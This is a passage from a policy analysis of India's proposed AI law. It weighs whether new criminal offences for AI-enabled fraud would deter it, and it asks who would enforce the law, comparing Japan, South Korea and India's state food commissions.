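### Whether criminal penalties deter

Nappinai accepts that general laws can apply to AI, but thinks specific offences would deter people better. In Mint's *Need a clear distinction between real and AI-generated content*, Panda similarly argues for graded penalties, with small ones for minor offences and prison for serious fraud or deception.

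For ordinary fraud, new offences would change little. Panda's bill sets a maximum sentence of three years, the same as the IT Act already sets for identity theft and cheating by impersonation, as Krishnamurthy's list of offences shows. The bill would raise the maximum fine from ₹1 lakh to ₹10 lakh and cover some deception that involves no theft or cheating, such as a fake political endorsement. But criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that fraudsters use other people's bank accounts and SIM cards to hide their identities. Money spent on tracing fraudsters would probably prevent more fraud than another offence with the same sentence.

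The argument is stronger for companies, whose managers are easy to find and can weigh the consequences. An offence like Italy's could punish a manager who endangered people by switching off a mandatory safeguard. Pardhi's approach of reserving criminal liability for repeat violations is sensible here, because a company that has already been penalised cannot claim it did not know the rule.

The government may be reluctant to go even that far. In 2023 it persuaded Parliament to remove or soften criminal penalties for minor offences in 42 Acts, to make it easier to do business.

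### Who would enforce it

*India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) criticised the Governance Guidelines for blaming weak enforcement of existing laws while offering almost nothing to improve it. A new Act would have the same weakness unless Parliament decided who would enforce it, and Vaishnaw has not named a regulator.

Pardhi's single ethics committee would soon be overwhelmed. If India had 10,000 AI systems in policing, lending and hiring, and each took one expert ten working days to review, the work would take 100,000 working days, or more than 400 full-time reviewers for a year, not counting repeat reviews when systems changed. The committee would also depend on the central government for its members and funding while deciding whether that government's agencies could use surveillance.

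Japan avoided the problem by passing a law with almost nothing to enforce. Its Act sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harm and give advice, but it contains no fines. India could pass a similar law quickly, and it would give the AIGEG a legal basis and a right to ask questions. But Japanese companies have long followed official guidance, while in India, MeitY's 2024 requirement to get permission for AI models lasted only two weeks. A Japanese-style Act also would not have given the widow in Hyderabad a right to an explanation.

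South Korea relies mainly on its science ministry. India would find that harder to copy because it is a federal country, and its Constitution makes the states responsible for police and public health. State governments also run much of the welfare system, and the computer system that removed the widow's family belonged to one of them.

Sector regulators could enforce an AI law in finance and telecoms, and a new national authority could cover uses that have no regulator, such as hiring tools and companion bots. For public services, the law could build on bodies that already hear complaints. Every state is supposed to have a food commission, which handles appeals from people denied rations. If an AI law let these commissions demand a system's records and order officials to check a decision, a widow denied rations would not have to go to the High Court or wait for a new regulator in Delhi.
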